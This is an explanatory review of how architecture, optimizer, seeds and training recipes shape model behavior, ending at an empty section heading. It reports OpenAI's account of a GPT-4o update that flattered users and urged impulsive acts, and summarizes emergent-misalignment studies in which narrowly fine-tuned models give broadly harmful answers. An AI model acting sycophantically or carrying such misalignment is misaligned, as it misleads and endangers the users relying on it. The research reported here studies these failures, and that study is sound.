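# How architecture, optimizer and training recipe shape a model's behavior

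## What it means to attribute a model's behavior to how it was trained

Model behavior attribution is the branch of machine-learning research that traces a trained model's behavior back to what produced it. A neural network starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the network does well on a set of examples. Developers choose both the examples and the training method, which consists of the shape of the network, the rule for changing the parameters, and the sequence of training stages. Two models trained on the same examples by different methods can get the same score on a benchmark (a standard test) but rely on different cues and fail on different inputs. Attributing a behavior to the method means finding out how much of that behavior a different method would have removed.

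In April 2025 OpenAI had to ask how training had changed the behavior of its own product. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, patched the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

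OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a model update to a combination of changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The explanation is most specific about feedback. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' clicks can favor agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

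OpenAI says that it often tests many small adjustments independently before combining them into one model and evaluating that model for launch, and that each of these changes had looked beneficial alone. But its launch process included no evaluation for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, the trial users liked the model, and the only warning came from a few expert testers who thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI does not report how sycophantic the model was with only one of the changes. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account of the role of thumbs-up clicks is plausible but remains a hypothesis. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to refine "core training techniques and system prompts", which addresses the whole process rather than any particular change.

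### The learning algorithm and the ATTRIB workshops

A learning algorithm is everything that turns a training dataset into a model. It is a function $A(D, s)$ that takes a dataset $D$ and a number $s$, called the seed, and returns a model. The seed fixes the network's random starting parameters and the random order of the training examples, so changing $s$ alone gives a different model.

Several parts of a model's design and training can shape its behavior. The architecture is the structure of the network, such as its layers and its type of attention (the mechanism by which a language model relates one word to others). The optimizer is the rule for updating the model's parameters using gradients, which measure how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Hyperparameters are settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which scales each update. Data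 augmentation alters the training examples, for instance by cropping or flipping images, so that the model sees varied versions of them. The training recipe is the sequence of training stages and their objectives. For a chatbot, the stages are typically pretraining on a lot of text, then supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning.

The GPT-4o update shows that dataset and algorithm can be hard to separate. Fresher data belongs to $D$ and a new reward signal belongs to the recipe, but the clicks behind that signal are also data. Reinforcement learning makes the separation harder, because the model learns from responses it wrote itself, and a different algorithm would have led it to write different ones. An experimenter comparing algorithms can hold the prompts and the source of the ratings fixed, but not the text the model trains on.

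A 2023 workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, addressed the general question under the title Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB). Its organizers described three open problems. The first was which data sources within LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned images, matter for training a good image model. The second was which component of a language model implements addition. The third was "which algorithmic choices really drive performance", and their example was whether language models need reinforcement learning to become aligned. In their account, all three problems share the need to tie behavior back to factors in the training pipeline that people can control or reason about.

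The question about algorithms has had the least settled place of the three. The 2023 example was whether reinforcement learning is *necessary*, which is a question about what would have happened without it. The organizers of the 2024 edition kept the question about algorithms, according to NeurIPS's page for that year, but changed the example to how one can best align models to human preferences, which is a question about design. A survey of the field, *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (2025), sorts attribution methods by whether they explain behavior through input features, training data or internal components, with no heading for the learning algorithm. The workshop edition scheduled for 12 December 2026 is titled *ATTRIB: Workshop on Data Attribution and Provenance*. Researchers often compare optimizers and architectures, but usually to learn which one scores higher, and much less often to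 learn what else changed.

### Attribution as a counterfactual

Work on data has a clean formulation that carries over. Karchmer, Neel and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, describe data attribution as answering counterfactual questions: what would the model's prediction be if its developers had trained it on a different dataset? For learning algorithms, the dataset stays put and the algorithm changes. Let $f$ be some measurable behavior, say the percentage of test conversations in which a model endorses a user's false claim. The effect of using algorithm $A$ instead of algorithm $B$ on dataset $D$ is then

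$$\Delta_f(A, B) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[f(A(D,s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[f(B(D,s))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ stands for the average over seeds. In words: train many models with $A$ and many with $B$, all on the same data, measure the behavior in each, and subtract one average from the other.

Under this definition, an algorithm has an effect only relative to an alternative, so the claim "the optimizer caused this" is incomplete unless it names the other optimizer. Everything else has to stay equal, including how carefully each side was tuned. The experimenter also has to choose $f$ in advance, so the comparison can miss a difference that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI had this problem, and methods such as ModelDiff try to address it by searching for differences between models. Finally, the formula compares averages. If $A$ always produces mildly sycophantic models, while $B$ produces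 mostly harmless ones and occasionally a severely sycophantic one, $\Delta_f$ can be zero even though the difference would matter to a developer.

### Why one model from each side is not enough

Most real comparisons involve one model from $A$ and one from $B$. The difference between them reflects both the choice of algorithm and the random seeds, and further testing of the same two models cannot separate these effects.

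*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examines how much chance affects the outcome of training. It covers 50 pretraining runs of a family of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size used the same code, hyperparameters and source text, and differed only in their starting parameters and the composition of their training batches.

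Average accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers varied. The researchers compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of the model trained with seed 0, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 for most of training. On a four-option test with about 25% agreement by chance, this means that two models trained with different seeds gave the same answer to roughly five in eight questions. A researcher who asks why such a model got a particular question wrong should therefore consider that the same model trained with another seed might have got it right.

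At 410 million parameters, two of the ten seeds had sudden spikes in training error and ended with accuracy far below the rest. Suppose someone compared two of the ten runs at random, believing they came from different algorithms. Of the 45 possible pairs, 16 contain exactly one of the two outliers, so more than a third of the time this person would find a large effect of a difference that did not exist.

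These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the problem partly shrinks with size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart the next-word predictions of sibling models are over the course of training. The siblings first become more alike, then diverge sharply, then slowly converge again. Larger models converge again faster, and the smallest never do. But siblings converge more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words, where most of the behavior people care about presumably shows up.

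The noise also persists at the model sizes that academic researchers use to compare architectures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that random initialization and data order can change benchmark accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. A published gain of 2% for a new architecture may therefore be due to chance. Fine-tuning has the same problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) had been ranking recipes by single runs, then repeated one recipe, changing only the random seed. The spread between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which accounts only for uncertainty from the limited number of test questions.

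Fixing only the initialization or only the data order does little to reduce the random variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares three groups of five 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation of the final loss (the model's prediction error) was 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the two sources added up as independent errors do, the combined figure would be about 0.0105. Five models are too few to estimate a spread precisely, but either source alone was evidently enough to produce most of the variation.

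Distinguishing the effect of a training change from random variation between seeds requires training several models, and how many depends on the behavior. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a preliminary training stage on artificial tasks. For one configuration with 3 billion parameters, it compares three seeds trained with the extra stage and three without. The effect on every category of practical task had the same sign in all three pairs. The effect on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single pair could have suggested that the stage either helped or hurt. If seeds alone give a behavior a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between one model from each side has a standard error of about 2.8 points. With five models per side, the standard error of the difference in averages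 falls to about 1.3. A 4-point effect would therefore be hard to tell from chance with one model per side but fairly clear with five.

### When training choices interact

Another difficulty, which more seeds do not resolve, is that the effect of one choice can depend on the others. In a hypothetical example, a team trains image classifiers and measures how often they rely on a spurious feature, such as the photograph's background, that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. The team considers a new optimizer and a new augmentation scheme, and trains each combination with enough seeds to make the noise negligible.

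| Reliance on the background (invented figures) | Old augmentation | New augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Old optimizer | 10% | 20% |
| New optimizer | 14% | 40% |

The new optimizer adds 4 points with the old augmentation and 20 with the new one. Both are correct answers to the counterfactual question, asked from different starting points. Likewise, the new augmentation adds 10 points with the old optimizer and 26 with the new one. If the team tests each change separately against the baseline, it will expect the two together to add 14 points, but they add 30. If it starts from the finished model and removes one change at a time, it will credit them with 20 and 26 points, a total of 46, which is more than the 30 points actually gained.

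The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. It averages a change's effect over every order in which the changes could be introduced. With two changes there are two orders, so the optimizer gets (4 + 20)/2 = 12 points and augmentation gets (10 + 26)/2 = 18, which sum to the total gain of 30. But the team would not see a 12-point difference from switching the optimizer in either setting. If it already uses the new augmentation and is considering going back to the old optimizer, it should expect to lose 20 points.

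According to OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, the changes looked fine individually but went wrong together. The changes may have interacted, but the explanation fits a simple sum of their effects equally well. Several changes might each have raised sycophancy by too little to notice without a dedicated test, and those increases might have added up. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring sycophancy in some of the intermediate combinations of changes.

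Ten choices with two options each, a modest number for a modern training recipe, make $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different learning algorithms. An exact Shapley value requires the average behavior of each, which at five seeds apiece means 5,120 training runs. Most projects don't run even three seeds of a single recipe. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models, even in fine-tuning, because of the expense.

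Designs that use fewer runs assume that some interactions between changes don't matter. Testing each of the ten changes alone against the baseline takes 11 configurations, or 55 runs at five seeds each. In the invented example, this would have given an estimate of 4 points for the optimizer's effect. Testing every pair of changes as well brings the total to 280 runs. That would reveal the jump to 40%, but it would miss any effect that appears only when three or more changes are combined.

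## Experiments that retrain a model with one choice changed

The most direct way to estimate $\Delta_f(A, B)$ is to change one choice and retrain on the same data. If everything else stayed the same, a difference that clearly exceeds the variation between seeds was caused by the change. Comparing finished models from two companies doesn't show which choice caused a difference, because the models usually differ in many ways.

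Retraining a model is expensive, so researchers mostly use this design on small models or when fine-tuning larger ones. It is also hard to change only one thing. A learning rate that suits one optimizer can work very badly with another, so a researcher who swaps optimizers must either keep a learning rate that favors the old one or retune it, which changes two things.

### Data augmentation and texture bias

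An early example concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify images by scanning them with small learned filters. Geirhos and colleagues had tested CNNs trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Their test images combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a knife with elephant skin. People tended to answer "knife", while the networks tended to answer "elephant". It was unclear whether the networks' architecture or their training caused this texture bias.

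In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) retrained convolutional neural networks (CNNs) with different data augmentation and measured their shape bias. They tested each network on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the percentage of images for which the network named the shape, out of those for which it named either the shape or the texture correctly. ResNet-50, a common CNN, had a shape bias of 19.5% after training with random crops, which sometimes contain as little as 8% of a photograph. Hermann and colleagues suspected that these crops cut through outlines and so made texture the more reliable cue. Training with center crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 28.4%, and all four architectures they tried improved by 5 to 9 points.

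They then went back to random crops and added other changes one after another: color distortion, blur, noise, less aggressive cropping, more frequent augmentation and longer training. Shape bias rose to 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Changing the learning rate and weight decay produced a similar trade-off, so some of the shift might come from fitting ImageNet less well. That can't explain all of it, because color distortion and blur together raised shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7% with no loss of accuracy. Changes of architecture and training objective had smaller effects than augmentation.

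In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what the blended images measure. They point out that the "texture" in these images includes color and fragments of outline, and that it fills the background as well as the object. They instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% of their accuracy under the same shuffling.

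The gap between 80% accuracy kept under smoothing and 28% under shuffling is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing two networks under the same treatment avoids this problem. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy under shuffling, against 28% for the one with basic training, so the architecture alone does not explain the drop. But the modern recipe changed regularization, augmentation and training length together, so this comparison cannot show which change helped. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that some modern augmentations resemble the shuffling, so the second network may have done better because it had trained on similar images.

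Hermann and colleagues' experiments still show that changing the augmentation changes a model's score on the blended images. But retraining can't settle whether that score should be called "texture bias".

### Softmax and attention sinks

Many language models direct a lot of attention to the first token of a text even when that token carries little meaning, a pattern called an attention sink. In each attention head (one of many attention units working in parallel), the model computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how relevant an earlier token $j$ is to the current token $i$. The usual softmax function turns scores into weights:

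$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Softmax attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head must give weight to some tokens even when none are useful. The sigmoid function, $a_{ij} = 1/(1+e^{-s_{ij}})$, converts each score to a weight separately, so all the weights can be close to zero.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained small models with softmax attention and with unnormalized sigmoid attention. Their baseline had about 60 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, and was trained on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. The share of heads with a sink was 18.2% with softmax and 0.4% with sigmoid, and the two models predicted text about equally well (a loss of 3.73 with softmax and 3.70 with sigmoid). At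 1 billion parameters, replacing softmax with sigmoid cut the share of sink heads from 45.1% to 2.5%, and loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10.

Their most informative control kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, so that they again added up to 1. Sinks returned in 30.2% of heads. This suggests that sinks depend on the normalization rather than on the particular curve that converts scores to weights. All four unnormalized variants in the 60-million-parameter experiments stayed below 1%, so the random seed is unlikely to explain the difference. One normalized variant also had almost no sinks, but it allowed negative weights, so the attention within a head could still cancel out.

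Another variant gave each head an extra learned position that contributes nothing to the output, so the head could put unwanted attention there. About 73% of heads then had a sink at the extra position, and none had one at the first token. Other architectural changes mattered much less. Sinks appeared with every method of encoding word order that Gu and colleagues tried, and also when the model had no such encoding.

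They also varied the rest of the learning algorithm, and the data:

| Choice | Effect on attention sinks |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Lower rates delayed and weakened sinks, even with extra training steps to compensate |
| Batch size | No effect |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) | Sink heads rose from 15% with none to 41% at a setting of 0.5, then disappeared at extreme settings that ruined the model |
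| Amount of data | Sinks disappeared when the model trained on much less text for the same number of steps |
| Fixed token in second or third place | The sink moved to that token |
| Loss that treats several opening tokens as a given prefix | The sink spread over the prefix |

Softmax's normalization creates the need for a sink, but the data and the loss influence where it forms, and optimization influences how strong it gets. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a simple task in which the model must act only at a trigger token, any softmax model with low enough error must have a sink. In the paper's experiment, replacing softmax with ReLU, which is unnormalized, and changing nothing else removed the sink at comparable accuracy.

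Few results can be attributed to architecture more clearly than this one. But an attention sink is an internal pattern, and Gu and colleagues leave open whether it helps or harms a model's performance on tasks.

### Optimizers and forgetting

Researchers mostly judge optimizers by speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that this habit comes from convex problems, where the error surface is a single bowl and every good optimizer reaches the bottom, so they differ only in speed. A neural network's error surface has many low points, and optimizers that take different paths can end in different ones. On this view, an optimizer has an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The optimizer therefore helps determine which of the functions the architecture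 can represent are reachable by training.

Their main example is forgetting. Many optimizers update the parameters $\theta$ by a rule of the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta P g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient, $\eta$ the learning rate and $P$ a matrix that rescales the gradient. In Adam and its variant AdamW, $P$ is diagonal: each parameter gets its own step size, regardless of what the others are doing. Several parameters may then all move to correct the same error, overshoot, and have to move back. Pascanu and colleagues think that this wasted motion spreads what the network learns over more of its capacity than necessary. In Shampoo, $P$ also has off-diagonal entries, which take account of how parameters interact. They therefore expected Shampoo to produce more compact representations and to leave more room for later tasks.

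They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network with one small hidden layer was trained on three versions of the digits in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, started all three from the same parameters, and averaged the results over ten seeds. At the end of training, Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three tasks. Its representations also had lower effective rank, meaning they varied along fewer independent directions. In a second test, a two-layer network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. It was accurate only on the last pair when trained with Adam, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference.

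These tests show that changing the optimizer can change what a network forgets, and the separate tuning makes them fairer than many optimizer comparisons. They don't show that lower rank is the reason, because rank and forgetting changed together and nobody changed the rank while keeping the optimizer fixed. The networks were also tiny and trained on digits, so the results are little guide to the size of the effect in a language model, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as "akin to thought experiments".

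Evidence from pretrained models suggests that the effect also exists outside MNIST, but it gives reason to doubt any general ranking of optimizers. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, studied Muon, a newer optimizer that, like Shampoo, works on whole matrices of parameters. When a model had been pretrained with Adam, fine-tuning it with Muon gave worse results than continuing with Adam, and they present evidence that the switch disrupts knowledge gained in pretraining. The damage grew with the strength of the updates and shrank with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains only small added matrices. The effect of the fine-tuning optimizer thus depends on the pretraining optimizer, so a finding that Shampoo causes less forgetting may not hold for a model pretrained with a different optimizer.

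### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The best-developed comparison of training recipes also concerns forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a 3-billion-parameter language model math, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and for reinforcement learning (RL), in which only correct answers earned a reward. They trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and old skills. Models trained with RL improved on the new task with almost no loss of old skills, while those trained with SFT lost old skills as they improved, most sharply when the new task was math.

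Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods, and settled on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

the average distance between the answers of the original model $\pi_0$ and those of the fine-tuned model $\pi$ on prompts $x$ from the new task. In a toy version with digits, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models it was 71%. Changes in the parameters themselves predicted forgetting much less well.

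Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy version to test the explanation directly. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Since many sets of labels were correct, they could calculate which one lay closest to the original model's own answers. A model trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than one trained with RL. So RL's advantage in this setting came from the answers it trained on, which stay close to what the model would have written anyway. A comparison on the science task supports this. An RL variant that learned only from its correct answers behaved like full RL, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT.

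*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting under SFT, across datasets, model families and sizes. It reports that a smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then performed worse on the new task, even with more training. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute this in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They revisited the case where *Retaining by Doing* found the strongest forgetting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions, and found SFT settings that matched RL on the new task with essentially no forgetting. On tool use, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1 point lower on the new task but lost 9 fewer points on old skills.

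That seriously challenges the claim that SFT forgets *because* it trains on other people's answers. It doesn't fully overturn Shenfeld and colleagues' result, because they also searched over many settings and compared the best trade-offs, and because Joshi and colleagues mainly compared SFT with self-distillation rather than RL. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer and learns to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. After careful tuning, SFT was competitive with self-distillation on science and tool use. On bar-exam questions it was clearly worse, gaining less (23 points against 27) and forgetting more (10 points against 5). Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. Training on the model's own answers probably helps, but much of the severe forgetting under SFT came from aggressive settings.

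### Fine-tuning settings and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can also add unwanted behavior. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In several studies that vary the fine-tuning method, the amount of training seems to matter more than the finer settings.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with two versions of LoRA. One added a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, and the other added rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Misalignment followed a similar pattern in both. The two versions also differed in learning rate and a scaling factor, so opposite effects could have canceled out. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning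 schedules and found no meaningful difference in the outcome. Misalignment instead increased as the loss on the narrow data fell.

Stopping training early may therefore help prevent broad misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models as they learned to write insecure code and found that, on average, 93% of the learning happened before any broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

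The type of supervision can also affect how misaligned a model becomes. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained student models on harmless prompts under a misaligned teacher. Students became more misaligned when they learned to match the teacher's full next-word probabilities than when they only imitated its text. Students that wrote all the text themselves and had the teacher score it also became more misaligned than those that imitated the teacher, even though training on its own answers may protect a model's old skills.

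Rao and colleagues' study shows that datasets that seem equivalent can differ in ways that affect the result. Their misaligned models appeared to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and then to resist further corruption, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered models again.

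### Matching two algorithms

Every comparison in this section depends on what the researcher holds equal. A researcher can compare two algorithms with the same settings, tuning effort, final training loss or amount of computation, and these choices can lead to different conclusions.

Unequal tuning can greatly distort comparisons between optimizers. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several of which reportedly trained language models twice as fast. They found that much of the earlier work had used a poor learning rate for the AdamW baseline. Correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. They then tuned every optimizer, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change improved the result. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast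 as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times.

Comparing optimizers at identical settings can still be unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Small tuning errors could also change the ranking. Soap, for example, lost its lead over Mars when run at twice its best learning rate. Rankings could also flip between the middle and the end of training. Wen and colleagues found that Muon did better than Mars, while a concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because the other group used much smaller batches.

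Equal tuning effort still leaves open what to tune *for*. Joshi and colleagues' results on science questions, in percentage points, show what difference this makes:

| Rule for choosing settings | Method | Gain on new task | Loss of old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on new task | SFT | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Best on new task | Self-distillation | 38.3 | 6.4 |
| Best on new task and old skills combined | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
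| Best on new task and old skills combined | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |

SFT causes more forgetting under one rule and less under the other, with the same models, data and search. A developer who looks only at the new task should expect the results in the upper half of the table.

Matching models on training loss removes the objection that one has simply learned more than the other. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 6 million parameters on English until they reached a fixed loss, then on Spanish until they reached another fixed loss. Those with a higher learning rate in the Spanish phase forgot more English, although all had learned Spanish equally well by this measure. But models with low learning rates need many more steps to reach the same Spanish loss. With equal computation, they would have learned less Spanish, which might have explained part of their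 better retention of English.

Loss can also be too coarse a measure. Wen and colleagues found that training loss and loss on unseen text followed roughly the same relationship for every optimizer. This limits how different the solutions can be on average, but it doesn't refute Pascanu and colleagues, because the MNIST tests concerned forgetting, which a single loss on general text does not measure.

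Comparisons of optimizers also depend on how computation is measured. Wen and colleagues measure speed mainly in training tokens, but Muon and similar optimizers do extra work at each step, which a good implementation can keep below 10%. An optimizer that reduces the tokens needed by a factor of 1.1 but takes 10% longer per step saves no time.

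## Comparing trained models to find unexpected differences

In all of these retraining experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what to measure, such as shape bias, attention sinks or forgetting. Other methods search already trained models for any differences between them. Whether these methods can also identify which training choice caused a difference depends mostly on which models they compare.

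### ModelDiff

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares two learning algorithms by which training examples the resulting models rely on. Suppose one algorithm produces classifiers that recognize cats by their fur, and another produces ones that use shape. When classifying a cat in an odd pose, the fur-based classifiers should depend on training photographs with similar fur, and the shape-based ones on photographs with similar poses.

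The goal is to find a *distinguishing transformation*. This is an edit $F$ to the input that changes the predictions of models trained with one algorithm but has little effect on models trained with the other. In the case studies, the effect of an edit is the average change in a model's confidence in some label $c$, such as "spider":

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[p_c(F(x)) - p_c(x)\big],$$

where the average runs over test images $x$ and seeds $s$. This effect plays the role of $f$ in the counterfactual definition, so ModelDiff is a way of finding an $f$ worth measuring. The definition alone lets in useless edits, such as invisible noise tuned to fool one set of models. Shah and colleagues therefore also require that the edit add something that occurs naturally in the data and that people can recognize.

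There are far too many possible edits to try them all, so ModelDiff looks for clues in the training data, using datamodels. A datamodel is a linear model that predicts a network's output on one test example from which training examples were included:

$$f(x, S') \approx \theta_x \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S'}.$$

Here $f(x,S')$ is the margin by which a network trained on the subset $S'$ favors the correct label for $x$. The vector $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$ has a 1 for each training image in the subset and a 0 for each one left out, and $\theta_x$ holds one weight per training image. To estimate the weights, the researchers train thousands of networks on random halves of the training set, record each network's output on $x$, and run a regression that pushes most weights to zero.

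The whole procedure for finding what algorithm $A$ uses and algorithm $B$ does not is as follows:

1. Fit a datamodel for every test image under each algorithm, and scale each vector of weights to length 1.
2. For each test image, subtract from $A$'s vector its projection on $B$'s vector. The remainder, called the residual, is $\theta^A - (\theta^A \cdot \theta^B)\,\theta^B$.
3. Run principal component analysis on the residuals of all the test images. This finds the weighted combinations of training images that account for most of the variation among the residuals.
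4. For each combination, look at the test images whose residuals align with it best, and guess what they have in common.
5. Edit test images to add that feature, and measure the effect on 500 models from each algorithm.

In an invented example, the only two training images are a spider on a leaf and a spider on a web. For some test image, $A$'s scaled datamodel is (0.6, 0.8) and $B$'s is (1, 0). Projecting $A$'s datamodel onto $B$'s gives (0.6, 0), and subtracting that leaves a residual of (0, 0.8). The subtraction removes the influence that both algorithms share, and what remains points to the web.

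Before anyone looks at images, a numerical check tests whether $\|\Theta^A u\|^2 - \|\Theta^B u\|^2$ is large for each combination $u$, where $\Theta^A$ and $\Theta^B$ are the matrices of all the datamodels for the two algorithms. Shah and colleagues prove that, if datamodels predicted outputs perfectly, this number would equal the difference in how strongly the two algorithms respond when the training set is reweighted along $u$.

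They tried the method on three pairs of algorithms. The table gives the change in average confidence, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Edit | Label | Effect on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (crops and flips) or none | Spider web over the image, 30% opacity | Spider | +11 with, +1 without |
| | Yellow polka dots, 30% opacity | Salamander | +14 with, +2 without |
| Pretraining on ImageNet or none | Yellow square, 40 pixels wide | Landbird | −4 with, +12 without |
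| | Human face in the background | Landbird | +4 with, −1 without |
| High or low learning rate, with small or large batches | Black-and-white patch, 6 pixels | Dog | +9 high, +14 low |
| | Two bright rectangles, 8 pixels | Truck | +2 high, +7 low |

For the spider web, Shah and colleagues also report effects of 13 and 15 points on the models trained with augmentation. They describe the edit that produced the 13-point effect only as "moderate" and give no strength for the one that produced the 15-point effect.

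Probably no one would have thought to test whether pretraining makes a bird classifier respond to human faces. The method also finds differences that a comparison of predictions would miss. When Shah and colleagues kept only the test images on which the two algorithms usually gave the same answer, they recovered nearly the same combinations of training images in five of the six cases. The match was looser for the human face.

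Because both algorithms train on the same dataset and the results average over many models, ModelDiff can attribute a difference in behavior to the difference between the algorithms. If the algorithms differ in several ways, though, it can't isolate which one is responsible. The augmentation comparison is the clearest because only the augmentation changed. Allowing smaller crops also made the models more sensitive to both the web and the dots, which fits Hermann and colleagues' suspicion that aggressive cropping encourages reliance on texture. The learning-rate comparison changed the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size together, so their effects can't be separated. The pretraining comparison changed the data as well as the recipe, since pretraining added all of ImageNet's photographs, and the models with and without pretraining used different learning rates.

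The two sides of each comparison also differed in accuracy: 89% against 82% for augmentation, 89% against 64% for pretraining, and 93% against 89% for learning rate. Some of the differences in behavior may exist only because one side had learned the task better. But accuracy alone doesn't predict which side relies more on the odd cues. The more accurate models responded more to webs and dots in the augmentation comparison, and less to patches and rectangles in the learning-rate comparison.

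The method takes a lot of compute. Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 networks per algorithm to study augmentation and 50,000 per algorithm for each of the other comparisons, or 440,000 in total. On the bird images, 5,000 networks per algorithm gave datamodels similar to those from 50,000, but one comparison would still require 10,000 networks.

This probably explains why ModelDiff does not seem to have spread to language models. In the closest later work, *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether small models can stand in for larger ones. They trained language models of several sizes on ten different data distributions. Changing the data generally affected the losses of a 57-million-parameter model much as it affected those of a 760-million-parameter model, which took 175 times as much computation. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters,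 were unreliable on two of six tests.

For image classifiers, Khaddaj and colleagues also estimated datamodels from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the target. The correlation between predicted and actual losses fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. The small drop is encouraging, but 0.21 is already low, partly because of randomness in training. Using small models to save compute in ModelDiff would also require the *difference between two algorithms* to carry over to large models, which these experiments did not test.

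### Crosscoders and what only one model represents

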